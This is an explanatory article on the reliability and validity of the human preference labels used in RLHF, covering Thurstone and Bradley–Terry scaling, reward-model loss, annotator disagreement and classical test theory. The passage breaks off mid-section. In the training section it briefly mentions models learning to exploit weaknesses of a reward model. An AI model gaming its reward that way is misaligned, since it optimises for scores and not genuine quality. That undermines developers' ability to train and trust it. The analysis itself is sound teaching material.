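# Reliability and validity of the human feedback used to train AI systems

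## Measuring what cannot be observed directly, and how human feedback does it

Psychometrics is the study of how to measure attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, anxiety or an attitude. It developed around tests and questionnaires, and its two central questions are how much of a score is error (reliability) and whether the score means what its users take it to mean (validity). Both questions now apply to artificial intelligence, because developers train language models partly on people's opinions of what the models write. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect human judgements, use them to learn a way of scoring outputs, and train the model to produce outputs that score highly.

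One such judgement comes from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL, an older and weaker model, gave only the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions can change, and suggested checking a current source. The annotator (a person who judges AI outputs) preferred GPT-4's response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) use this pair as the running example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. The recorded preference is a label, which is a single judgement by one annotator, either a rating of one response or a choice between two.

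It is unclear what the label measures. Accuracy is the natural reading, since Zuma left office in 2018. But the preferred response is also longer, more courteous and more cautious, and an annotator who knew nothing about South African politics could have given the same label for any of those reasons.

### Constructs, latent traits and scores

Psychologists regularly face this gap between behaviour and attribute. Hurlstone's university lecture slides, *The Importance of Psychological Measurement*, use the example of working memory, the mental system that stores and processes information over short periods. In the operation span task, people check simple sums while trying to remember unrelated words, one shown after each sum (BEAR, then DRILL, then JOB). The score is the number of words they recall in the right order. If one person scores 44 and another 28, the psychologist concludes that the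 first has the larger working memory. Working memory cannot be observed directly, so this conclusion depends on a theory that connects recalling words under distraction to working memory.

The task also requires participants to get 85% of the sums right, because otherwise they could neglect the arithmetic and put all their effort into the words. This rules out one alternative explanation for a high score. The South African comparison has no similar safeguard, since its two responses differ in accuracy, length and caution, and a preference for one could reflect any of these.

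A construct is the attribute that a measure is intended to capture, as the measure's users define it. A latent trait is an attribute that people infer from behaviour because they cannot observe it. The two terms overlap heavily, and Kline (2020), in *Psychometrics*, treats constructs simply as latent variables. *Constructs*, a chapter of an online textbook on psychological assessment, gives the example of a person's level of depression, which a clinician cannot measure directly and infers from indicators such as behaviours or questionnaire answers. The observed score is the number that the measurement procedure yields. In RLHF, the construct usually has a name like "helpfulness", and the label is the indicator.

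A preference label is a weak indicator because it is close to a one-item test. The rater answers one global question, "which is better?", about something that has several facets. Kline considers a questionnaire with one item, "I am happy with my life", and calls single-item measures far from ideal. Life satisfaction also has several facets (family, work, health), and a person's mood on the day can change the answer, so psychological tests almost never consist of one item. Developers compensate by training on tens of thousands of labels or more, most of them about different responses.

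Collecting more feedback helps only up to a point. If a developer could put the same question to annotators indefinitely and average the results, psychometricians would call that average a true score, but the name is misleading. Denny Borsboom, a psychometrician at the University of Amsterdam, objects that the measuring procedure defines the true score, so the score can represent a psychological attribute only if the attribute is defined by the same procedure. His objection applies to RLHF with little change. The average judgment of unlimited annotators, given a particular set of instructions and a particular interface, is a well-defined quantity, but it may not be the same as helpfulness. If every annotator favors long responses, averaging their judgments won't remove that bias.

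R. Michael Furr's textbook *Psychometrics* (Furr, 2021), now in its fourth edition, covers the whole subject and emphasizes the reasoning behind measurement over proofs and procedures. Furr and Bacharach (2008) wrote the first edition, Bacharach and Furr (2014) wrote the second, titled *Psychometrics An Introduction*, and Furr wrote the third. The first part of the book opens with scaling, which covers the conditions under which numbers can represent amounts. Reliability and validity get a part each. A fourth part covers threats to good measurement, such as careless answering and tests that work differently for different groups. A fifth covers advanced methods, including generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores among its sources, and item response theory, which models an answer as depending on both the person and the question.

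Most of this has a counterpart in RLHF. For example, treating a reward of 4 as twice a reward of 2 is a scaling mistake, and an annotator's preference for long responses behaves much like a response bias in a questionnaire.

### From labels to a trained model

RLHF starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, shows what that means in practice. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, on receiving a fragment about who was US president in 2006, supplies George W. Bush and then wanders off into scraps of web text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the further training, responds in two tidy sentences. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe in 2022:

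1. Developers train the base model on examples of instructions and good responses, roughly 10,000 of them for InstructGPT, so that it responds to requests.
2. They give this model a prompt and sample two or more responses to it.
3. Annotators say which response they prefer, usually on a graded scale. A five-point scale leaves room for a tie in the middle; an early Anthropic interface had eight points and left none.
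4. Developers train a reward model on the labels. This is typically a language model whose final layer now outputs one number, and training adjusts it until preferred responses tend to outscore rejected ones, under a formula from 1952 called the Bradley–Terry model. InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts.
5. The language model writes responses to a set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

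The last step has a brake on it. Liu and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model before this step. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\tau$ sets the weight of the penalty for that difference. Without the penalty, the model may learn to exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of getting better. Including the penalty in the standard objective therefore amounts to accepting that the reward model is a faulty instrument, though $\tau$ does not identify the faults.

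Annotators using the eight-point scale recorded how strongly they preferred a response, but the developers reduced these ratings to a binary choice before training the reward model. Lambert also points out that a preferred response is not necessarily a good one, since it only has to beat the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Developers accept this because people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

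Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in May 2023, trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. It has the same objective and is simpler to run, but the annotators, the question and the labels do not change, so any errors in the labels remain.

### Where human labels still enter

For some tasks, developers can replace human judgment with a program that checks whether a mathematical answer matches the key or whether code passes its tests, and use the result as the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a program gives the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, while a learned reward model has flaws that the model being trained can exploit. The book acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked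 this way.

Preference labels were central to training InstructGPT, but DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, relied on them less. By Lambert's account, R1's developers first ran large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable reasoning problems. They used reward models for general preferences only in the final stage, alongside more checkable problems, to refine the model.

In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert reports that text written by models has also largely replaced human-written examples for instruction training. It is less clear how far models have replaced people in labeling preferences. Academic studies find that labels from AI judges work about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and the mix of human and AI labels behind their latest models is not public. Evaluation also still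 depends on people for benchmarks and reference answers.

Human labels therefore remain in use mostly for tasks that have no answer key. This makes annotators harder to evaluate, because the easiest way to judge their work is to compare it with an answer key.

### The response, the annotator and the instrument

A school arithmetic test measures the pupil, and the questions are the instrument. In RLHF, the developer usually wants to measure the response. The annotator answers a question, as the pupil does, but is part of the instrument, along with the instructions, the screen and the other response in the comparison. In Liu and colleagues' formulation, every response to a prompt has an unobserved reward, which represents its quality, and the labels are noisy evidence about that reward.

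An essay examination is a better parallel. Kline counts examiners as a source of error in any test whose scoring calls for judgement. The usual check, as Kline describes it, is to have two examiners mark the same work independently. The correlation between their marks indicates how much the examiners' quirks matter. Examiners also become less precise after their initial training without retraining. Annotators working through a long queue of comparisons are in much the same position.

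The same labels can be evidence about the responses or about the people who rated them. Some research uses them to learn what people value. The annotator is then the object of measurement, and the prompts and responses work like items in a questionnaire. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Position* when they ask whether annotators' labels express attitudes the annotators really hold. One of their two datasets is PRISM, which also supplied the South African example.

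| Setting | Object of measurement | Instrument | Differences between the people who answer or judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic test | The pupil | The questions | The result |
| Essay examination | The pupil, through the essay | The essay question, the marking scheme and the examiner | Error, if examiners differ |
| RLHF | The response | The annotator, the instructions, the screen and the rival response | Usually error |
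| Study of values | The annotator | The prompts and responses on show | The result |

The choice of role affects how disagreement is interpreted, as the final column shows. When two annotators disagree about a response, a developer who wants to know its quality treats the disagreement as error, while a researcher who wants to know what people value treats it as information. No statistic computed from the labels alone can determine which interpretation is right, because that depends on the construct being measured. A project that averages out disagreement during training and then describes its model as aligned with human values has used both interpretations, and should probably explain how they fit together.

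### Three assumptions

Ghafouri and colleagues identify three assumptions in the RLHF pipeline: each person has a preference about the response, the labelling task captures that preference, and combining labels recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. Other researchers have already challenged the third, arguing that disagreement sometimes reflects real differences in values. Ghafouri and colleagues concentrate on the first two, which they treat as matters of degree. They grant that the pipeline's assumptions are a reasonable approximation for many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response. The South African pair is probably one of these.

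The assumption that a preference exists fails most plainly when an annotator has no reason to have one. An annotator who has to rate a routine greeting, for example, will still enter a number. The assumption can also fail on important subjects. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people's answers to the same questions on several political issues correlated only weakly from one occasion to the next. Many respondents seemed to have no stable opinion but gave an answer anyway. For factual tasks, the assumption is instead that the annotator can tell a right response from a wrong one, and the risk is that the annotator doesn't know enough to do so.

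Even when annotators have a real preference, their answer may depend on how they are asked for it. In 1971 experiments, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people would choose one option over another yet put a higher number on the option they had rejected. RLHF datasets contain both choices and ratings, so a developer who switches from one to the other may change how the responses rank as well as the format of the data. The wording of the question matters too, since one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting.

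Aggregation is easiest to examine with numbers. Lambert gives an example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day, with a blunt response and a warm one. Suppose that 100 annotators compare them and 60 choose the warm one. At least three quite different populations would produce that count:

- 60 people firmly prefer warmth and 40 firmly prefer bluntness.
- All 100 lean slightly towards warmth and choose it 60% of the time.
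- 20 firmly prefer warmth, and the other 80 have no preference and guess, which adds another 40 votes on average.

A majority vote produces the same label in all three cases, but the sensible response differs. The first population may want two styles of assistant. The second shares a weak preference, which a developer can reasonably train on if it is treated as weak. In the third, most of the labels express no preference to aggregate.

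One round of labelling cannot separate these populations. Asking the same annotators again, after they have forgotten their first choice, can partly separate them. In the first population, everyone repeats the earlier choice. In the second, 52% do (0.6² + 0.4²), and in the third, 60% do (the 20 with firm views and half of the 80 who guess). A repeat would clearly identify the first population, but 52% and 60% are too close to tell apart reliably with 100 annotators and a single repetition.

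## How comparisons between answers become a numerical scale

Annotators only choose between responses, but a reward model trained on many of their choices gives each response a numerical score, such as 1.2 or 0.4. The next stage of training relies on the gaps between these scores. About a century ago, psychologists worked out how to turn such choices into scores. The more often people contradict each other, or themselves, when comparing two things, the closer together the psychologists' method places the two things on the scale.

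### Order, distance and ratio

Numbers have an order, distances and ratios, but data may support only some of these. Stanford's *Models*, a chapter of an online textbook on measuring AI systems, describes the standard types of scale. They differ in how much someone can change the numbers without making a true statement false.

| Scale | Harmless changes | What the numbers express | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
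| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps different things distinct | Sameness | Area codes |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Order | Leaderboard position |
| Interval | Adding a constant, or multiplying by a positive one | Order and relative distance | Degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Order, distance and ratio | Length |

Ranking answers requires that people can compare every pair, with ties allowed, and that their preferences are transitive, so that anyone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Measuring how far apart the answers are requires more than this. Two helpful responses can't be combined so that their helpfulness adds up, as the lengths of two rods do when they are laid end to end. Attributes like helpfulness can be measured on an interval scale at best, and only indirectly.

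### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, described such a route in 1927. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, starts from the fact that a person who compares the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions does not always choose the same one. The impression a specimen makes must therefore fluctuate around some most common value. Thurstone defined the scale so that these fluctuations follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The person prefers whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment, so fluctuations often reverse the order of two specimens that lie close together and rarely reverse the order of two that lie far apart. This gives the law:

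$$S_1 - S_2 = z_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

$S_1$ and $S_2$ are the specimens' positions on the scale, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of their fluctuations, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two fluctuations within one judgement. $z_{12}$ is the proportion of judgements that favour specimen 1, converted into units of the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.50 and 84% becomes about 1.

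With a separate correlation for every pair, the equation has more unknowns than the data can determine, so Thurstone worked through five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. Case V, the simplest, assumes that the correlation is zero and that every specimen has the same standard deviation, which becomes the unit of the scale. The equation is then $S_1 - S_2 = 1.414\,z_{12}$. If 69% of judgements favour specimen 1, the specimens lie 0.70 units apart. If the judges are perfectly consistent and always favour specimen 1, $z_{12}$ is infinite, and the data give the order of the specimens but not the distance between them.

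Thurstone's *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928) was intended as a severe test of Case V. For all 210 pairs of 21 nationalities, 239 Chicago undergraduates underlined the nationality they would rather associate with, guessing if necessary. Thurstone calculated one position per nationality and used the 21 positions to predict the proportion of students who preferred one nationality to the other in each pair. The predictions were off by an average of 3 percentage points. Some of this error was ordinary noise, since proportions for pairs that appeared twice in the questionnaire differed by 2 points.

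### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model with a simpler formula in 1952, unaware that Ernst Zermelo had devised it for chess in the 1920s. Each item $i$ has a positive strength $w_i$, and the probability that it beats item $j$ is its share of their combined strength:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j} = \Lambda(\lambda_i - \lambda_j), \qquad \lambda_i = \log w_i, \qquad \Lambda(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

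$\lambda_i$ is item $i$'s position on the scale. $\Lambda$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Thurstone's Case V has the same structure but uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that in practice the two usually fit data almost equally well. If 69% of people prefer A to B and 69% prefer B to C, Bradley–Terry predicts that 83% will prefer A to C, and Case V predicts 84%.

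A common scale also yields predictions about pairs that nobody has compared. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) analyses a taste test of four versions of a product in which no taster compared versions 3 and 4. The 372 comparisons of other pairs give version 3 a strength of 0.229 and version 4 a strength of 0.143, which implies a 62% chance that a taster would prefer version 3 to version 4. Bradley then checked the model against a less restrictive one with a separate proportion for every pair, and found no reason to doubt the simpler model. That check needs many people to judge the same few pairs. A preference dataset where most pairs have only one label doesn't provide the observed proportions it requires.

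### The Rasch model, and why it is the same model

Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, used the same function for tests in 1960. In the Rasch model, the probability that a person answers a question correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Lambda(\theta - \delta)$$

where $\theta$ is the person's ability and $\delta$ is the question's difficulty, both on one scale. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If a second competitor takes the place of the question, with its strength in the place of the difficulty, the formula becomes Bradley–Terry. Both models are a logistic function of the difference between two latent positions.

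Hamilton and colleagues also present a derivation by David Andrich from 1978, which is more informative about annotators. Imagine that an annotator has a private standard of difficulty $\delta$, and that responses $i$ and $j$ each pass or fail it independently, as the Rasch model describes. There is a winner only when exactly one passes. The probability that the winner is $i$ is then

$$\frac{e^{\lambda_i-\delta}}{e^{\lambda_i-\delta}+e^{\lambda_j-\delta}} = \frac{e^{\lambda_i}}{e^{\lambda_i}+e^{\lambda_j}}$$

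An advantage of comparisons is that an annotator's severity (a constant tendency to rate low or high) cancels out. A harsh annotator and a lenient one would give different ratings to the same response, but if they differ only in severity, they choose between two responses in the same proportions. Anyone who collects ratings has to estimate severity separately, for instance with the many-facet Rasch model.

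### The reward model's loss

Bradley and Terry estimated one free number for each product. That would be useless for language models, which can write a practically unlimited number of responses. A reward model instead uses a neural network that reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs the position $r(x,y)$. For $n$ labels, with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one, training minimises

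$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Lambda\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

This is the negative log-likelihood of the Bradley–Terry model. Liu and colleagues show that if the network's last layer is a weighted sum of features of the text, fitting that layer amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. The network can therefore score a response that no annotator has seen, using the features it shares with responses that annotators have compared. Direct preference optimisation also fits the Bradley–Terry model. Stanford's lecture slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* give a response's position on its scale as a constant times the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the model in training and its probability under the reference model.

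If response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.4, the difference of 0.8 gives a predicted probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.8}) \approx 0.69$ that an annotator prefers A. The label adds $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$ to the sum if the annotator chooses A, and 1.17 if the annotator chooses B. Training raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's by an amount proportional to how unexpected the choice was, which is 0.31 for A and 0.69 for B.

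Adding 100 to both scores gives 101.2 and 100.4. The difference is still 0.8, so the probability and the loss stay the same, and no number of labels could show which pair of scores is right. Ratios of rewards are therefore meaningless, and a positive score does not mean that a response is good. Because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the arbitrary constant can differ between prompts. A reward of 5 for a poem and 2 for some tax advice is no evidence that the poem is better. This does no harm in reinforcement learning, which also compares responses to the same prompt, but it means developers cannot set a fixed quality threshold across prompts unless they have other evidence for one.

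Adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, but multiplying the scores changes them. If answer A scores 2.4 and answer B scores 0.8, the model predicts that 83% of annotators will prefer A; doubling both scores raises that to 96%. The logistic function therefore fixes the scale's unit but not its zero point. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons and if the model's assumptions hold, the estimated reward converges to the true one up to an additive constant.

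The same work recommends comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. The information a comparison gives about the distance between two rewards is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that one response wins. This product falls from 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to win to about 0.05 when one wins 95% of the time. But annotators are least likely to have a real preference when the responses are close.

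### How the assumptions fail

The scale depends on four assumptions: responses differ along one dimension, all annotators share one scale, choices follow a consistent order across pairs, and labels are independent of each other.

According to Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, the reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste into one number. Bradley reports that the Bradley–Terry model usually fitted food and consumer tests well, and that when it failed, one of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

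The Bradley–Terry model can overstate the difference between two nearly identical answers. For example, annotators might compare an explanation, the same explanation with a spelling mistake, and a poem on the same subject. Perhaps 95% prefer the clean explanation to the misspelt one, but they split evenly between the misspelt one and the poem. The model converts the 95% into a score gap of 2.9 and the even split into a gap of zero, so it predicts that the clean explanation will also beat the poem 95% of the time. That is implausible, because correcting one spelling mistake should hardly affect the choice between an explanation and a poem.

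Thurstone's full equation fits this case better. Annotators' impressions of two near-copies rise and fall together, so the correlation $\rho$ is close to 1, and even a small distance produces a lopsided vote. With $\rho = 0.98$ and standard deviations of 1, a 95% vote implies a distance of only 0.33. If the poem's fluctuations are independent, the clean explanation then beats the poem 59% of the time. Case V sets this correlation to zero, and Bradley–Terry has no term for it.

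When judges do not share a scale, pooling their choices can hide their disagreement, as it does in Bradley and Terry's data from 1952. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, each making five comparisons per pair of diets. The first judge preferred diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and the second preferred it in seven. Bradley's analysis found a large effect of diet, which came from the judges' disagreement. The pooled totals of 8, 12 and 10 wins out of 20 suggest instead that the diets were similar and the judges indifferent.

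Thurstone saw this risk, and the 1927 paper allows a group of judges to stand in for a single judge as long as the group is not "split in some curious way". In the nationality study, the predictions were worst for Jews, with an average error of 6 points. Jewish students made up 15% of the group and prejudice against them was common among the rest, so Thurstone suspected that opinions of Jews might have two peaks. A divided group can therefore show up as a slightly worse fit, but only when people have judged many overlapping pairs.

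*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes cycles in human preferences, which rule out a consistent ordering, to different qualities deciding different pairs. Suppose that response A has no errors and is curt, B has one error and is friendly, and C has two errors and is very friendly. An annotator who overlooks a difference of one error but notices a difference of two will prefer B to A and C to B for their friendliness, but A to C for its accuracy. Each choice is reasonable, but no set of scores for the three responses can match all three choices.

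If each of these preferences wins 70% of an equal number of labels, every response has the same number of wins. For a given number of labels on each pair, Bradley–Terry scores depend only on how many wins each response has. All three responses therefore get the same score, and the model predicts an even split for comparisons that went 70–30. If the developer instead collects ten times as many labels on A against C as on each other pair, the best fit ranks A first, B second and C last, which contradicts the majority in two of the three pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove more generally that when no set of scores matches the preferences, training finds the closest approximation, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The ranking can then depend on which pairs the developer chose to label.

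Cycles can also arise when every annotator is consistent. If one annotator ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies this idea to a single language model, whose cyclic choices may come from a mixture of individually coherent orderings. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, an alternative to Bradley–Terry that represents each response by several numbers and can reproduce a cycle. When it does, there may be no best response to train towards.

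Uneven spacing is a milder fault than a cycle, which destroys the ranking as well as the distances between scores. If 69% prefer A to B and 69% prefer B to C, but 95% prefer A to C instead of the predicted 83%, the order is sound and only the distances are wrong. As the Stanford chapter puts it, the scores keep their ranking but lose their interval scale.

Independence matters because the loss is computed as if every label were new evidence. An annotator who ranks four responses produces six pairwise labels, but they all come from one judgement and can never contain a cycle. Labels from the same person on different comparisons may not be independent either. If 100 annotators each give one label and 70 favour A, the standard error of that 70% is about 5 percentage points. If the 100 labels come from ten annotators who each give the same answer ten times, the standard error is about 14 points,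 but the formula for the loss is the same.

Even when data fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the resulting score may measure the wrong thing. Pukdee and colleagues show that a developer can guarantee a fit by drawing preferred responses from a "good" source and rejected responses independently from a "bad" one. A response's score is then the log of the ratio between its probability under the good source and its probability under the bad one. If the sources are a strong model and a weak one, the reward measures resemblance to the strong model, including its mannerisms.

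### What a 70% majority can mean

Suppose that 100 annotators each label one pair once, and 70 favour A. For this pair alone, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. As with the 60–40 vote on the two responses to the panicking user, very different populations lead to the same result:

| Population | Labels for A | Best-fitting gap | Two annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, changes answer |
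|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers and picks A 70% of the time | 70% | 0.85 | 42% | 42% |
| 70% firmly prefer A, 30% firmly prefer B | 70% | 0.85 | 42% | 0% |
| 40% firmly prefer A, 60% have no preference and guess | 70% | 0.85 | 42% | 30% |

Only the last column differs, and one label per person provides no data for it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that this is a limit of the data that no model can overcome. They count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and define persistent disagreement as the variance between people in their average answer. It is 0 if everyone wavers, 0.84 if everyone is firm, and 0.24 in the mixed population. Anonymous forced choices determine the 70% but are compatible with every value from 0 to 0.84. Any statistical test for telling two such populations apart must be wrong at least half the time for one of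 them, however many labels it uses.

The ambiguity goes back to Thurstone, who used the same equation for one observer judging the same pair many times (Case I) and many observers each judging it once (Case II). In Case I, the judgments vary because one person is inconsistent, but in Case II they can also vary because of lasting differences between people. Preference data usually resemble Case II, so a developer who treats all disagreement as noise is treating them as Case I data.

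Repeat labels can measure persistent disagreement about a pair if enough annotators judge it twice. Saravanan and colleagues show that this disagreement is exactly twice the difference between the table's last two columns, which gives 2 × (42% − 0%) = 0.84 for the firm population and 2 × (42% − 30%) = 0.24 for the mixed one. The formula holds only if annotators have forgotten their first answer. Repeat labels alone do not show how many people have no preference, so the interface has to let annotators say when they have none.

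Reward models may not even preserve the 70%. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that Bradley–Terry models predict similar reward gaps for pairs that divided annotators and pairs on which annotators largely agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. The loss favours a smaller gap for a divided pair, so the cause is probably a limit on what the network can learn from the text, which may give little sign that a pair will divide people. Some researchers have responded with reward models that explicitly represent a divided population.

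## What reliability means and how it is estimated

An annotator who sees the same pair of responses twice may not choose the same one both times, and two annotators often disagree. Classical test theory, which the psychologist Charles Spearman began to develop in 1904, provides ways to estimate how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from such inconsistency. Psychologists developed it for people taking tests, but the same algebra applies to scores given to a language model's responses.

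### Observed scores, true scores and error

The theory treats each observed score $X$ as the sum of a true score $T$ and an error $E$:

$$X = T + E$$

Furr and Bacharach illustrate this with invented people who fill in a self-esteem questionnaire. Ashley has a true score of 130 but takes the test an hour after getting a D in biology, and scores 120. Bob has a true score of 120 but has just learned that a law school accepted him, and scores 145. Ashley's true score is 10 points higher than Bob's, but her observed score is 25 points lower.

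The same thing can happen to responses. Suppose that annotators rate six responses on a scale from 0 to 20:

| Response | True score | Error | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +3 | 11 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| D | 12 | +3 | 15 |
| E | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| F | 12 | −3 | 9 |

Response A gets a higher rating than F, although F has the higher true score. A developer sees only the last column.

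The theory treats errors as random, assuming that they average zero, do not correlate with true scores, and do not correlate between measurements. The errors in the table meet the first two conditions exactly, because the weaker and the stronger responses have the same set of errors. Real ratings meet them only roughly. For example, nobody can overrate a response that deserves 20 out of 20, so errors near the top of the scale tend to be downward.

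For reliability, only random error counts as error. Price (2017), in the textbook chapter *Reliability*, describes non-native English speakers taking a test written for native speakers. If their scores fall short of their ability every time, the shortfall is part of their true scores. Hurlstone, in *Reliability*, imagines weighing a 1,000-gram gold bar three times on each of three scales. One reads 1,000 grams every time, another reads 1,300 every time, and the third reads 1,100, 800 and 1,200. The scale that always reads 1,300 is as reliable as the accurate one. If every annotator prefers long responses, that preference is also part of the true score, so averaging across annotators does not remove it.

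True scores also depend on the measuring procedure, as Borsboom's objection implies. In their encyclopedia entry *Reliability*, Chen and Krauss (2004) point out that a person can have one true score on an intelligence test in a humid, noisy room and another in a cool, quiet one.

### Four readings of the same number

Because errors do not correlate with true scores, the variances add up:

$$\sigma_X^2 = \sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2$$

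In the table of six responses, the true scores have a variance of 4, the errors 6 and the ratings 10. Reliability is the true share of the total:

$$R = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2} = \frac{4}{10} = 0.40$$

Furr and Bacharach set out four equivalent ways to read it:

| | Compared with true scores | Compared with errors |
|---|---|---|
| As a share of variance | True share: 4/10 = 0.40 | One minus the error share: 1 − 6/10 = 0.40 |
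| As a squared correlation | Ratings with true scores: 0.632² = 0.40 | One minus ratings with errors: 1 − 0.775² = 0.40 |

The two rows agree because the error contributes nothing to the covariance of $X$ with $T$, which is therefore $\sigma_T^2$. The squared correlation is then $(\sigma_T^2)^2 / (\sigma_X^2\sigma_T^2) = \sigma_T^2/\sigma_X^2$. In both rows, error accounts for 60% of the variance in these ratings.

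Better questions can raise reliability without changing what they measure. In an example from Furr and Bacharach, a questionnaire has a true variance of 292 and an error variance of 317, so its reliability is 0.48. Clearer wording cuts the error variance to 117, which raises reliability to 0.71. Clearer instructions to annotators could have the same effect.

### The standard error of measurement

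Reliability is a proportion, so it does not tell a developer how many points a rating is likely to be off by. The standard error of measurement does. It is the standard deviation of the errors:

$$\sigma_E = \sigma_X\sqrt{1-R} = 3.16 \times \sqrt{0.60} = 2.45$$

If errors follow a normal distribution, about 68% of ratings fall within 2.45 points of the true score and about 95% within 4.9 points, which is a wide margin on a 20-point scale.

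Even when reliability is high, measurement error can be large enough to matter. *Reliability*, a chapter of Stanford's textbook on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a benchmark with a reliability of 0.90, on which models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. Each score then has a standard error of 1.58 points and a 95% interval of about 3.2 points either way. Two models whose scores differ by less than that may change order when someone reruns the benchmark.

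The standard error is an average over scores that differ in precision. Chen and Krauss report that it tends to be smaller for extreme scores than for moderate ones. Choices between two responses follow the same pattern. Suppose 1 stands for a choice of response A and 0 for a choice of B. If 90% of annotators would choose A, the true score is 0.9 and a single choice has an error variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If annotators would split evenly, the error variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

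### Adding annotators

Nobody can observe true scores or errors, so developers have to estimate reliability indirectly. The classical method uses two parallel measurements, which have the same true scores, equal error variances and independent errors. The two measurements share only the true score, so their covariance is $\sigma_T^2$ and their correlation equals the reliability. If two interchangeable annotators independently rate the same responses and their ratings correlate at 0.40, one annotator's ratings have a reliability of 0.40. Chen and Krauss stress that there is no need to square the correlation.

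Averaging the ratings of $k$ such annotators leaves the true variance at 4 and divides the error variance by $k$. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the resulting reliability:

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

| Annotators per response | Error variance of the average | Reliability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.40 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

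The gains from adding annotators diminish quickly. The first two extra annotators raise reliability by 0.27, but going from 0.80 to 0.90 takes eight more. Furr and Bacharach set no firm cutoff, but for research they strongly prefer 0.70 or 0.80 to lower values, and they would want more when a score has practical consequences. Those standards are for scores interpreted one at a time, so they do not apply directly to the labels used to train a reward model, which learns from many at once.

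The formula also assumes that the new annotators are as good as the old ones. Suppose a developer has three annotators per response and adds three who enter random numbers with the same variance of 10. Spearman–Brown predicts that reliability will rise from 0.67 to 0.80, but it falls to 0.43 because the random ratings dilute the real ones. The average of all six ratings has a true variance of 1 and an error variance of 1.33.

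### What each estimate counts as error

A developer has to choose which measurements to treat as parallel, and the choice determines what counts as error.

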